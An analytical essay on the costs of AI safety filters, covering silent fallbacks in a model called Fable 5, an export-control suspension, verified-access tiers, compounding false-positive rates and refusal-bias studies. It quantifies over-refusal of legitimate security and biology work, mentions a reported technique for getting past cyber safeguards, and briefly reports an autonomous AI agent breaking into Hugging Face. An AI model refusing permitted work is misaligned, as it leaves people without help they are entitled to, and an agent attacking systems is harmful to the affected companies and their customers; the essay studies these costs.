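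Hiding a safeguard from users removes most of the evidence about its errors. A user who doesn't know about a block can't report it, appeal it or mention it in a survey. A benchmark would record a poor answer as a lack of ability and count no refusals. Only Anthropic could have found the mistakes, by reviewing its own interventions, and it hasn't published the results of any such review.

Users also couldn't have detected the hidden limits from the quality of the answers. If 3 percent of the model's answers were poor for ordinary reasons and another 0.03 percent were poor because of the limits, only about 1 in 100 poor answers would be deliberate. A wrongly restricted researcher would almost certainly blame the model or the prompt, and many unaffected users might suspect sabotage.

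The blogger mkotlikov argues in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that users can work around a mistaken refusal when they see one, but may build on an answer that was quietly weakened. A bad training script, for example, could waste a week of expensive computing before anyone notices.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them. It objects mainly to the hidden filters. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the AI-development category entirely.

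Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and API customers would get a reason for the refusal. The company apologized and warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Its revised system card omits the estimate of affected traffic, so the 0.03 percent figure applies to a safeguard that lasted only a few days.

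Complaints about blocked AI research would probably have risen after the change even if the filter's accuracy hadn't changed, because users could now see its decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had been checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when the conversation dropped to Opus 4.8. The answers were so good that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being notified. This mistaken block did little harm, but it would have gone uncounted if it had been hidden.

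### A stricter cyber filter in July

Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a suspension of less than three weeks, with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block a technique that researchers at Amazon had reported. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The report also says that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

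Even a small increase could matter. Suppose the new classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 coding requests, and a programmer's tools send 200 requests a day. The programmer would run into a new block about once a week.

The benefit is also open to question, by Anthropic's own account. The company's tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software flaws, and it described the work as routine defense. It argues more broadly for a wide safety margin because someone who gets slightly past the filter will reach only low-risk material. That is a good reason to have a margin, but less clearly a reason to widen it each time someone gets slightly into it, because every extension blocks more ordinary work. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile for honest users if it helped end the suspension.

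Unlike the launch version, this change took away something users already had. A programmer who had used Fable 5 for debugging in June could find the same request blocked in July.

The effect would be hard to measure by comparing the two months, because the public had used the launch version for only three days and many subscribers came back to a new limit on how much of their weekly allowance they could spend on the model. Running both classifiers on the same conversations would avoid both problems, and Anthropic has the data to do it.

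### What an 85 percent cut means

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. Its staff rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, describing permitted uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. They produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across Anthropic's products.

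The 85 percent is a share of earlier fallbacks, and some of those were blocks that Anthropic intended. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Type of request | Blocked before | Blocked after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school biology | 900 | 50 |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | 100 | 100 |
| All biology fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 |

Fallbacks drop by 85 percent in this example, or by 94 percent if only the first row counts as false positives, but nothing changes for an honest virologist. The real update seems to have had a similar pattern. Anthropic wrote that users should see far fewer fallbacks on lab results and symptoms, while virology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model. The chemists at the antiviral firm near Kuala Lumpur would have gained very little.

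Fallbacks could also fall because a filter catches fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic's check makes a large drop in detection less likely, but the company says only "generally" and gives no rate.

The percentage is also hard to convert into a share of biology traffic blocked. If Fable 5 had been blocking nearly all biology requests, an 85 percent cut would leave about 15 percent blocked, provided people asked the same questions. But Anthropic had probably made smaller fixes since June, as the protein question suggests, so the starting rate could have been lower. And once biologists who had given up hear that a filter is looser, they may return with harder questions, which would raise the rate again.

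Anthropic updated the filter on its own apps and platform on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow, so for a while some customers would have had the new filter while others still had the old one. Anthropic could compare the two groups over the same weeks, though it would have to allow for differences in how they use the model.

Two other changes affect how much a fallback hurts the user and how often fallbacks happen. By August, blocked biology questions went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so the replacement answer was probably better. Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. If those users move to a model outside the Fable line, Fable's fallback rate will fall even if its filter stays the same, because the people it blocked most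 often will have left.

### Fewer false positives with a wider margin

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports that changes to the cybersecurity safeguards released with Fable 5.1 cut false positives by 60 percent. This figure measures false positives rather than the fallbacks measured in August, so it depends on which blocks Anthropic counts as mistakes.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block." It reports fewer of them for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch. It also says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyber tasks, and that the classifiers will still block some benign requests as a precaution.

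Under that definition, a blocked request in the safety margin may not count as a false positive, although Anthropic had called such blocks false positives in June and August.

Accidental blocks could fall sharply without reducing the total number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose Fable 5 blocked 1,000 harmless security requests in a day, 500 by accident and 500 because they fell in the margin. If Fable 5.1 cut the accidental blocks by 60 percent, to 200, but its wider margin caught 800, it would still block 1,000 harmless requests. Anthropic could truthfully report the 60 percent improvement even though its users would notice no difference overall.

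The improvement probably wasn't only a matter of definition. On GlobeBench, an outside test where nearly all the refusals came from cyber safeguards, Fable 5.1 refused about half as many tasks as Fable 5. The test counted every refusal, whether or not Anthropic intended it. Its mix of tasks differs from live traffic, but the result is still good evidence.

The meaning of the 60 percent figure also depends on its baseline. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before the stricter July classifier. If the 60 percent figure uses the same baseline, programmers who had used the July version may have seen an even larger improvement. If the baseline is the July version, part of the improvement only reversed the extra blocking introduced in July.

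False positives remain a particular problem for security work. Security was not among the categories for which Anthropic reported its lowest false-positive rates in September, and the company tells people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates. According to the system card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, so a security professional might sometimes get more done by starting with Opus 5, the weaker model.

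### The newest models

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a blocking rate for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but that doesn't show how often Fable's filters block requests. The 60 percent improvement may not hold for Fable 5.2, because Anthropic widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 in response to its greater abilities and may have done so again.

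OpenAI and Google don't seem to publish a comparable figure for the share of live traffic their current models block either, so most public discussion of production blocking relies on numbers from one company, Anthropic. We can't infer from the missing figures whether OpenAI's and Google's filters block more or fewer honest users than Anthropic's.

Future blocking rates may be harder to interpret, even if companies publish them. Anthropic is working on using *trust signals*, or evidence about how far it can trust an account, on Opus 5 and 5.5, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. This could spare established customers many mistaken blocks. But two people could then get different results for the same harmless question, and a new firm would have had little time to earn trust. An average over all accounts would hide the difference between new and established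 customers.

Privacy arrangements could also make mistaken blocks harder to find. Anthropic is developing a system for business customers in which automated monitoring runs on conversations stored in the customer's own cloud infrastructure. The monitor could still count blocks, but Anthropic's staff might be unable to read a sample of them. If so, Anthropic would depend on customers to notice mistakes and agree to share confidential work as proof.

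## How errors add up across layers

The antiviral firm near Kuala Lumpur needs its data center to get chips, its cloud provider to accept it, Anthropic to keep its account open and the filter to let its requests through. A refusal at any one of these layers stops at least part of its work. The error rate of a single control therefore understates such a firm's overall chance of being wrongly blocked, by an amount that depends on whether the controls block the same users.

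### The combined rate

Let f_i be the share of legitimate users whom layer i blocks. If the layers' errors are independent, a user gets past layer i with probability 1 − f_i, and past all of them with the product of those probabilities. So

combined false-positive rate = 1 − ∏(1 − f_i)

where ∏ means multiplying across all the layers. Take rates of 2 percent for chip licensing, 3 percent for identity checks, 1 percent for account bans and 5 percent for the filter. (These are illustrations, not measurements.) Out of 10,000 honest firms, licensing stops 200. The identity check stops 3 percent of the remaining 9,800, or 294. Account bans then stop about 95 and the filter about 471. The total is 1,060 firms, or 10.6 percent.

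If errors at different layers aren't independent, the total can be anywhere from 5 to 11 percent. It is 5 percent, the largest single rate, if the filter would also have blocked every firm that failed earlier. It is 11 percent, the sum of the rates, if no firm would fail at two layers.

The figure that assumes independence is close to the upper limit because, at rates this low, few firms would fail twice by chance. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the total by a factor of two but cannot understate it by much. The range is much wider for strict controls. Four layers that each block 30 percent of honest users could together block anywhere from 30 to 100 percent. They would block 76 percent if their errors were independent.

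These limits apply to rates for the whole legitimate population, which developers don't measure, because only people who passed the earlier layers reach each later one. If the failures in the example overlap completely, the identity check and licensing together remove 300 firms that the filter would also have blocked. The filter then blocks 200 of the remaining 9,700, and the developer measures a rate of 2.1 percent instead of 5 percent. Multiplying each layer's pass rate among the people who reach it gives the correct overall pass rate whatever the overlap, but nobody has such rates for all four layers.

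Many people don't face all four layers. A student who uses a chatbot at home deals directly with only the account rules and the filter.

### Why the same people keep failing

Errors overlap when several controls rely on the same facts about a person or company. Chinese ownership matters to the export officer, to the data center that has to investigate its customers, and to Anthropic, which doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies. A recently founded company raises a red flag when it buys chips, is harder to find in the databases that cloud providers may consult, and has had little time to build a good record with an AI developer. A virologist's work can set off the filter, and a long run of flagged messages can then put the account at risk.

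Even the programs meant to help wrongly blocked users rely on some of these facts. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers an applicant's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone will divert the model's capabilities or compel access. BIS is also concerned about diversion, and Anthropic gives compelled access as a reason for its ownership rule. An honest firm that is blocked at one layer because of where it operates is therefore likely to face the same objection again.

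Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 honest firms share a trait that makes all four controls more likely to block them, and that every wrongful block falls on this group. To keep the same averages as before, the layers must block 20, 30, 10 and 50 percent of the group. If errors are independent within the group, 75 percent of its members are blocked by at least one layer. The rate for all 10,000 firms still drops from 10.6 to 7.5 percent, so the overall figure hides how heavily the errors fall on this group.

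When four controls all flag a firm because it has a Chinese parent company, they provide only one piece of evidence, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone four times as confident that the firm is dangerous. This holds even if, as defenders of the controls could argue, a company with a Chinese parent really is a greater risk at every layer.

Different layers can block different legitimate users. A vaccine laboratory in Boston would have a great deal of trouble with the biology filter but none with chip licenses, while a Chinese shopping company could have trouble only with the licenses. The true total for all users therefore probably lies between the limits, since some groups are blocked at several layers and others at only one.

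### Checks that must agree

Adding layers that can each block alone also catches more attackers. The alternative is to block only when two checks agree. If each check wrongly flags 5 percent of honest users and catches 80 percent of malicious ones, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Honest users blocked | Malicious users blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can block | 9.75% | 96% |
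| Both checks must agree | 0.25% | 64% |

Requiring the layers to agree cuts false positives by a factor of 39 but lets nine times as many attackers through. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attacker could do.

The two false-positive rates in the table add up to 10 percent, the same as the sum of the checks' separate rates. These sums are equal for any two checks, however much their errors overlap. If both checks wrongly flag exactly the same people, each rule blocks 5 percent of legitimate users, and requiring both checks to agree prevents no wrongful blocks. More overlap therefore means fewer legitimate users are blocked when either check can block alone, but more are blocked when both must agree.

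In Anthropic's two-stage filter, a probe that needs little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage instead of refusing them. This partly follows the agreement approach. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier it works with seem to pick up different signals, which is why the second check is useful.

The four main layers can't easily work this way, because they guard against different harms. A chip smuggler may never open a Claude account, so if BIS waited for Anthropic to become suspicious too, it would refuse almost no one. A bioweapon designer with a rented laptop would never deal with a license officer. Requiring agreement is more practical within a layer, for instance when staff have to confirm an automated flag before closing an account.

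### From requests to people

The 0.05 percent from Anthropic's silent run is a share of requests, so it can't go straight into a formula that counts firms. If refusals were independent, a user who sent 1,000 requests would have a chance of at least one refusal equal to

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 = 39 percent

If this filter replaces the 5 percent one in the four-layer example, a firm has a 5.9 percent chance of failing one of the first three layers or having a particular request refused. Its chance of failing one of those layers or getting at least one refusal in 1,000 requests is 43 percent. A company could truthfully advertise the 5.9 percent figure to a customer who sends 1,000 requests and so faces the 43 percent risk.

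The 39 percent figure also depends on how refusals cluster. A thousand users who each send 1,000 requests will get 500 refusals between them at a rate of 0.05 percent, but those refusals can fall in very different ways:

| Pattern of the 500 refusals | Users with at least one | Average for each affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 393 | 1.3 |
| Independent runs of five | 95 | 5.3 |
| All on ten users | 10 | 50 |

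Blocks can come in runs because a flagged message stays in the conversation. They are concentrated on a few users because some people's jobs consist of sensitive questions. Fable 5's launch filter, which Anthropic set to block almost all biology queries, was an extreme case of the last row. A novelist and a virologist who each sent 1,000 requests that summer would have had chances of a refusal close to 0 and 100 percent, respectively, so an average of the two would not have described either user's experience.

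Cumulative risk matters most for agents. An agent that makes 200 requests to finish a job has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one refusal if each request has a 0.05 percent chance of being refused, and a 63 percent chance if the rate is 0.5 percent. A user in a conversation can reword a refused question, but an agent may be working overnight with nobody there to do that. Each step also usually needs the result of the one before, so a refusal at step 190 may stop the job and leave the user with nothing usable from the first 189.

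According to the benchmark notes to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 and 5.1 scored zero on any OSWorld 2.0 task in which a safeguard intervened. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. Fable 5 also scored zero on such tasks in AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. On the other benchmarks, an Opus model took over and finished the task. The same kind of block can therefore make a user's whole task fail or only lower the quality of the result, depending on whether a weaker model can continue from the same point.

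In the same announcement, Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, can expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from Fable 5's previous ones. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Users can't work out from this average how many jobs will still fail. If a session that used to have ten interventions now has four, and the agent can't recover from any of them, the job still fails.

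### The June 2026 suspension

The clearest case of a weakness in one layer causing errors in another began three days after Fable 5 came out. At launch, Anthropic had also given a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

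The US order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by citizenship that evening. An IP address gives a rough location, and a payment card may show a country, but not whether the user is a citizen of it. A Canadian in Chicago, for example, looks like an American. Business accounts are even harder to sort because the users are the customer's employees or its own customers, and Anthropic may not know their names.

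An example with invented numbers helps to separate the errors. Suppose 100 million people could use Fable 5 and 25 million of them were American. The order was aimed at the other 75 million, so by its own wording all 25 million Americans who lost access were false positives, a rate of 100 percent. If Anthropic had already had an identity check that wrongly rejected 10 percent of Americans, close to the failure rate of one commercial selfie check, 2.5 million of them would have lost access instead of 25 million.

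In June, the lack of an identity check raised the error rate of an export control. An extra check would have prevented nine-tenths of these errors. The combination formula can't account for this because it holds each layer's error rate fixed, so a new layer can only add to the total.

To build the check, Anthropic would have had to ask a very large number of people for passports, and many would have refused or given up. The check also wouldn't have helped foreigners, who were the larger group in the example. If the order was meant to keep attackers away from a dangerous model, almost all of the foreign users were also false positives, and the rule itself caused those errors.

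It is harder to judge whether the order had a good reason. The letter gave no specific security concern. Anthropic believed the order rested on the Amazon researchers' report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In one case in the report, Fable 5 had written code to exploit a software flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 took almost no capability away from attackers.

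This account comes from the company that lost the sales, and officials may have had concerns they didn't share. They also had to act before anyone knew how far the method could be pushed, and the model had unusual hacking ability behind its filters. That is a reasonable case for a pause of a few days but a weaker one for 19 days, especially once the tests on other models were done.

The procedure also differed greatly from ordinary licensing, in which an applicant can respond before a refusal becomes final. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules. It argued that recalling models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied that standard to every leading developer.

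On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored that model on its own platforms on July 1, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow. Some organizations therefore regained the version with fewer safeguards before the public regained the heavily filtered one. Officials can vet a short list of known organizations but could never vet the public.

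For most Fable users, the suspension may have mattered more than the filters. It lasted 19 days, about a tenth of the time between the June launch and early December. Someone who never asks about biology or security might trigger the filters only a few times in six months, but still lost Fable for the whole suspension. The loss was limited because Opus 4.8 remained available, so the suspension was in effect a long fallback that nobody could turn off.

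Ending the shutdown also added errors at another layer, because the July classifier was stricter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Companies have reason to prepare for another order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would protect Americans from the next blanket shutdown, but they would also create a permanent check that some Americans would fail.

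### Who gets verified access

AI developers also use identity checks to undo blocks. In a verified-access program, the developer examines a professional once and then loosens the filter for that person's work. Anthropic's program for security work originally covered only Opus and Sonnet models, but since October 2026 it has included Mythos models too. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

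| Tier | Applicants | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations only | Penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations only | Testing power grids or interbank systems | 25 | None |

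Red Team reviews are taking longer than the target because of high demand. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application in depth with the US government. While waiting, applicants for either tier can use a lower tier if they qualify for it.

The evidence rises with the tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its registration details and attests to certain security measures, such as multi-factor login. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A small firm without these needs all of the following:

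- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, is similar. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares its three levels of access. When asked for code to exploit a published flaw in a popular web framework, the default GPT-5.5 either triggered a security warning or offered safer help. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but declined to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialized work, agreed to run it. OpenAI says it trained that version mainly to be more permissive, not to make it significantly better at hacking. Since June 1, individuals using OpenAI's most permissive models have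 had to turn on stronger account security.

Neither company seems to publish how many applicants it has admitted or rejected. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that OpenAI's goal for an earlier expansion was to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's announcement for GPT-5.5 gives no approval time.

Biologists have fewer ways to get less restricted access. In late August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences program developed with the US government, while other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models. When it launched Fable 5.1, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, though it was working to add others in the US and abroad. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already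 have service agreements with it, after considering their biosafety, security and planned work. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers."

The antiviral firm might have excellent evidence of its work and still not qualify, because Anthropic's program doesn't cover its country or it is too small a customer for OpenAI's.

### Does verification reduce errors or move them?

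Verification clearly helps the people who are approved, as Kassianik and colleagues found when GPT-5.6 Sol began solving most of their hacking puzzles. The reviewer has evidence about the person that the filter lacks.

In effect, the program requires two checks to agree. The filter fully restricts a request only if the request looks dangerous and the developer has not cleared the sender. The gain then depends on how many honest professionals get clearance. Take 1,000 penetration testers whose offensive requests the filter refuses 90 percent of the time, about the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol before verification, and assume that clearance lowers this to 10 percent. If they all send the same number of requests, the average changes as follows:

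| Testers who apply | Applicants approved | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| Half | 80% | 58% |
| Half | 100% | 50% |
| All | 80% | 26% |

These numbers are invented, except for the starting rate, but they suggest that participation can matter more than accurate reviews. When half the testers apply, approving every applicant lowers the average by only eight points, while getting every tester to apply lowers it by 32. The program doesn't help freelancers who don't know about it or won't hand over a passport.

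Verification also moves some errors from requests to applicants. A tester whose application Anthropic wrongly rejects will have trouble with most offensive work, not just a single message. Wrongful rejections are most likely for applicants with short records, such as a skilled tester who works alone and can't supply two certified colleagues, or a firm that opened six months ago. The firm's short record may already have caused trouble with its cloud provider. If the filter and the reviewer both misjudge newcomers, requiring both to agree does little to protect newcomers.

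A penetration-testing firm may need more than one approval. Approval normally covers work on an organization's own systems, but these firms mostly work for clients. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service offered to customers, with a target of about a week, and firms can apply only after they are accepted into the main program. Even if both reviews met their targets, a firm would wait about three weeks. If each review wrongly rejected 10 percent of honest firms, independently, 19 percent would be rejected at one of the two.

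Approval can come too late to be useful. A two-day approval is quick by office standards, but too slow for a hospital whose files an attacker is encrypting on a Saturday night. To be approved in time, the hospital would have to apply before it knew it needed access.

Approved users can face new errors too. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still stop permitted work, and the program doesn't loosen the biology filter. In the two higher tiers, every administrator of a Claude Console organization counts toward the user limit. If the organization exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose the program's access until it is back under the limit. Appointing one administrator too many could therefore cut off 75 testers, much as the June order cut off Americans along with everyone else.

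Errors about applicants are easier to find than errors about requests. Applicants know the outcome, have evidence to offer and can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. If Anthropic published how many applicants it first rejected and later admitted, outsiders would have a rough minimum for wrongful rejections, as they do for E-Verify. Some of those applicants would have become eligible only after their rejection, but the count would still be more informative than any number either company has released.

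Developers can sometimes screen users less closely if they limit what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and give users only specific results, such as a list of flaws or a suggested patch. Users can't ask the model for an exploit, so misjudging a user does less damage and the developer can admit more people. Anthropic made one such product, Claude Security, available with Mythos 5 to its enterprise customers in August.

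This approach works when the useful result is fairly harmless by itself. A patch usually is, although a detailed list of unfixed flaws could help an attacker who had stolen the code. The approach is much less helpful to a penetration tester, who needs a working exploit to prove that a client's system is vulnerable, or to the chemists at the antiviral firm, who need the molecular designs that Anthropic's filter withholds.

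## Who bears the cost

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. To reconstruct the attack, staff had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran the analysis on the company's own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

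The filters blocked a few engineers, who bore little of the cost. Their employer paid for their time and the extra computing, and the commercial providers lost some business. The company was still checking whether the attacker had reached customer data. If so, each hour of delay would have left those customers worse off, though they had never sent the providers' models a request.

Economists use the term *incidence* for who ultimately bears a cost, usually a tax. A tax on landlords, for example, can end up raising tenants' rent. The cost of blocking legitimate users, like that of a tax, tends to fall on whoever has the fewest ways to avoid it.

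### How users pass the cost on

When a blocked user can switch providers, the original provider bears part of the cost. A chemist who moved from Claude Opus 4.7 to Grok 4.20 would have seen refusals fall from 77 percent to 3 percent on the benign protein requests that Weidener and colleagues tested. The chemist still has the trouble of moving and may get worse answers. Anthropic loses a subscription and another company gains it, so the lost sale is not a loss to society as a whole, but it gives Anthropic a reason to improve its filter.

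Switching suppliers is harder for a buyer that every American supplier must refuse. If a data center in Kuala Lumpur can use Chinese chips instead, the US exporter bears most of the loss. If there is no comparable chip, the loss falls on the data center and then on its customers, who pay more for computing power. The exporter surveys covered only sellers, so they don't measure the buyers' share.

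Users who appeal must do more work before the cost moves back to the provider. Suppose an appeal takes two hours, the user's time is worth $50 an hour, and the chance of success is 10 percent, close to Anthropic's overturn rate in early 2026. Appealing is then worthwhile only if the account is worth more than $1,000 to the user, so people with less at stake will absorb the loss.

Compliance costs small organizations more per employee because much of the cost is fixed. If lawyers and paperwork cost $10,000, the twelve-person antiviral firm pays $833 per employee, while a company of 10,000 pays $1.

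### Groups with few alternatives

Small firms probably suffer most from licensing and identity checks, but nobody has measured this well. Almost all respondents to the CSIS exporter survey worked for companies with more than 500 employees.

Two cases at OpenAI suggest how much a user's size and publicity can affect access. OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its verified-access program by July 21, five days after the company disclosed the attack, according to a Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). OpenAI had an unusual reason to hurry, since the attacking agent ran on OpenAI's technology. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), an individual user says that a technical fault ended access that OpenAI had approved more than a month earlier. A new check then found the user ineligible,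 and support staff said they couldn't restore the old result. A second user reported a similar loss. These are only the users' accounts, and OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't share.

The evidence is weaker still for users in countries under license rules. The rule that covers Malaysia is only weeks old, and there seem to be no figures on how it has changed the price or supply of computing power there, so the cost to renters is inferred from how markets usually work.

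Foreign nationals can't get around a citizenship rule by paying or appealing. When Anthropic shut off access for everyone in June, Americans lost it too and had reason to complain. If companies add nationality checks before the next order, nearly all the loss will fall on foreigners, without Americans who share it and have reason to object. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are quietly moving out of open politics. Foreign users have little influence over US officials in any case.

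People without standard documents have a similar problem. OpenAI requires individuals in its cyber program to have a paid plan, stronger account security and a hardware security key. Most professionals can afford the plan and the key, but a refugee whose passport has expired may be unable to pass the identity check even if they can pay. Studies of selfie checks and employment checks show that some groups fail them more often than others, but AI companies don't seem to publish how many applicants they lose this way.

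### Security teams and academic biologists

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, described in detail how model refusals burden security teams. It calls this burden a "safety penalty." When a model refuses to decode a piece of malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly while an attack is under way. Attackers can avoid this by choosing a model that doesn't refuse.

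Talos suggests several ways around refusals, each with a drawback. A security team can host a model itself, but buying the hardware can take months. It can rent managed servers that don't add their own filters, but these are often scarce. It can send only refused requests to a smaller model it controls, which means maintaining two systems. Or an industry could share an unrestricted model, if its members can agree on rules for using it.

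Cisco, Talos's parent company, sells security products and data-center equipment, so it stands to gain if customers decide to run more of their own AI. Talos gives no refusal rate and instead advises organizations to measure their own. Talos says switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face doesn't report a delay, though some delay is likely because the first attempt failed. Hugging Face says AI let it finish in hours what would usually take days.

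Campbell and colleagues provide firmer evidence from student defenders, although they tested models from 2024. The models refused 34 percent of requests about malware analysis and 19 percent about incident response. They refused 50 percent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" when the student also claimed authorization, and 29 percent otherwise.

The evidence from working independent researchers is mostly testimony. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to their own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. The engineer objects to waiting several business days for an exemption, handing over an identity document and giving up special data-retention terms. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* also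 reports that the limits hinder legitimate defenders, but gives no count.

For academic biologists, there is better benchmark evidence but less evidence about actual losses. Wintermute and colleagues found that agents refused routine research more often than hidden hazards, and that this tendency grew stronger as the work required stricter biosafety precautions, up to the third of four levels. Scientists who work on dangerous pathogens would therefore tend to lose the most. But there seems to be no survey of how many hours laboratories have lost. A university scientist on a fixed grant can't raise prices to make up for lost hours, so the funder gets less research, and patients may wait longer for the results.

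### Language, dialect and background

Older moderation systems make more mistakes about some groups than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In another study they review, four hate-speech detectors correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs.

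The evidence on chatbots is more mixed, partly because studies change different things about the prompt. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) puts a short biography of the user before each question. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) assigns the model a persona, such as a Black person or a Muslim. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) compares prompts that differ by nationality, and *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares neutral prompts in English and Swahili.

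| Study | Model | More refusals | Fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Less-educated non-native speaker: almost 11% | No biography: 3.6% |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Average of 16 open-weight models | Black persona: 14.7% | Able-bodied persona: 4.2% |
| *Refusal Is Not Scored* | Llama 3.1 | North Korean: 72% | American: 33% |
| *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* | GPT-5.2 | English: 169 refusals | Swahili: none |

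Most of these gaps are specific to one model. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused the less-educated foreign users no more often than they refused the control. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none of the nationality prompts. Researchers who test models for bias may miss such gaps because standard preprocessing discards refusals before scoring.

The persona result doesn't necessarily mean that models refuse to help Black users, since a model that declines to speak as a Black person may still help one. White personas had a refusal rate of 12.3 percent, nearly as high. Refusals fell almost to zero in the newest Llama and Qwen models but rose in Gemma's second generation. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas.

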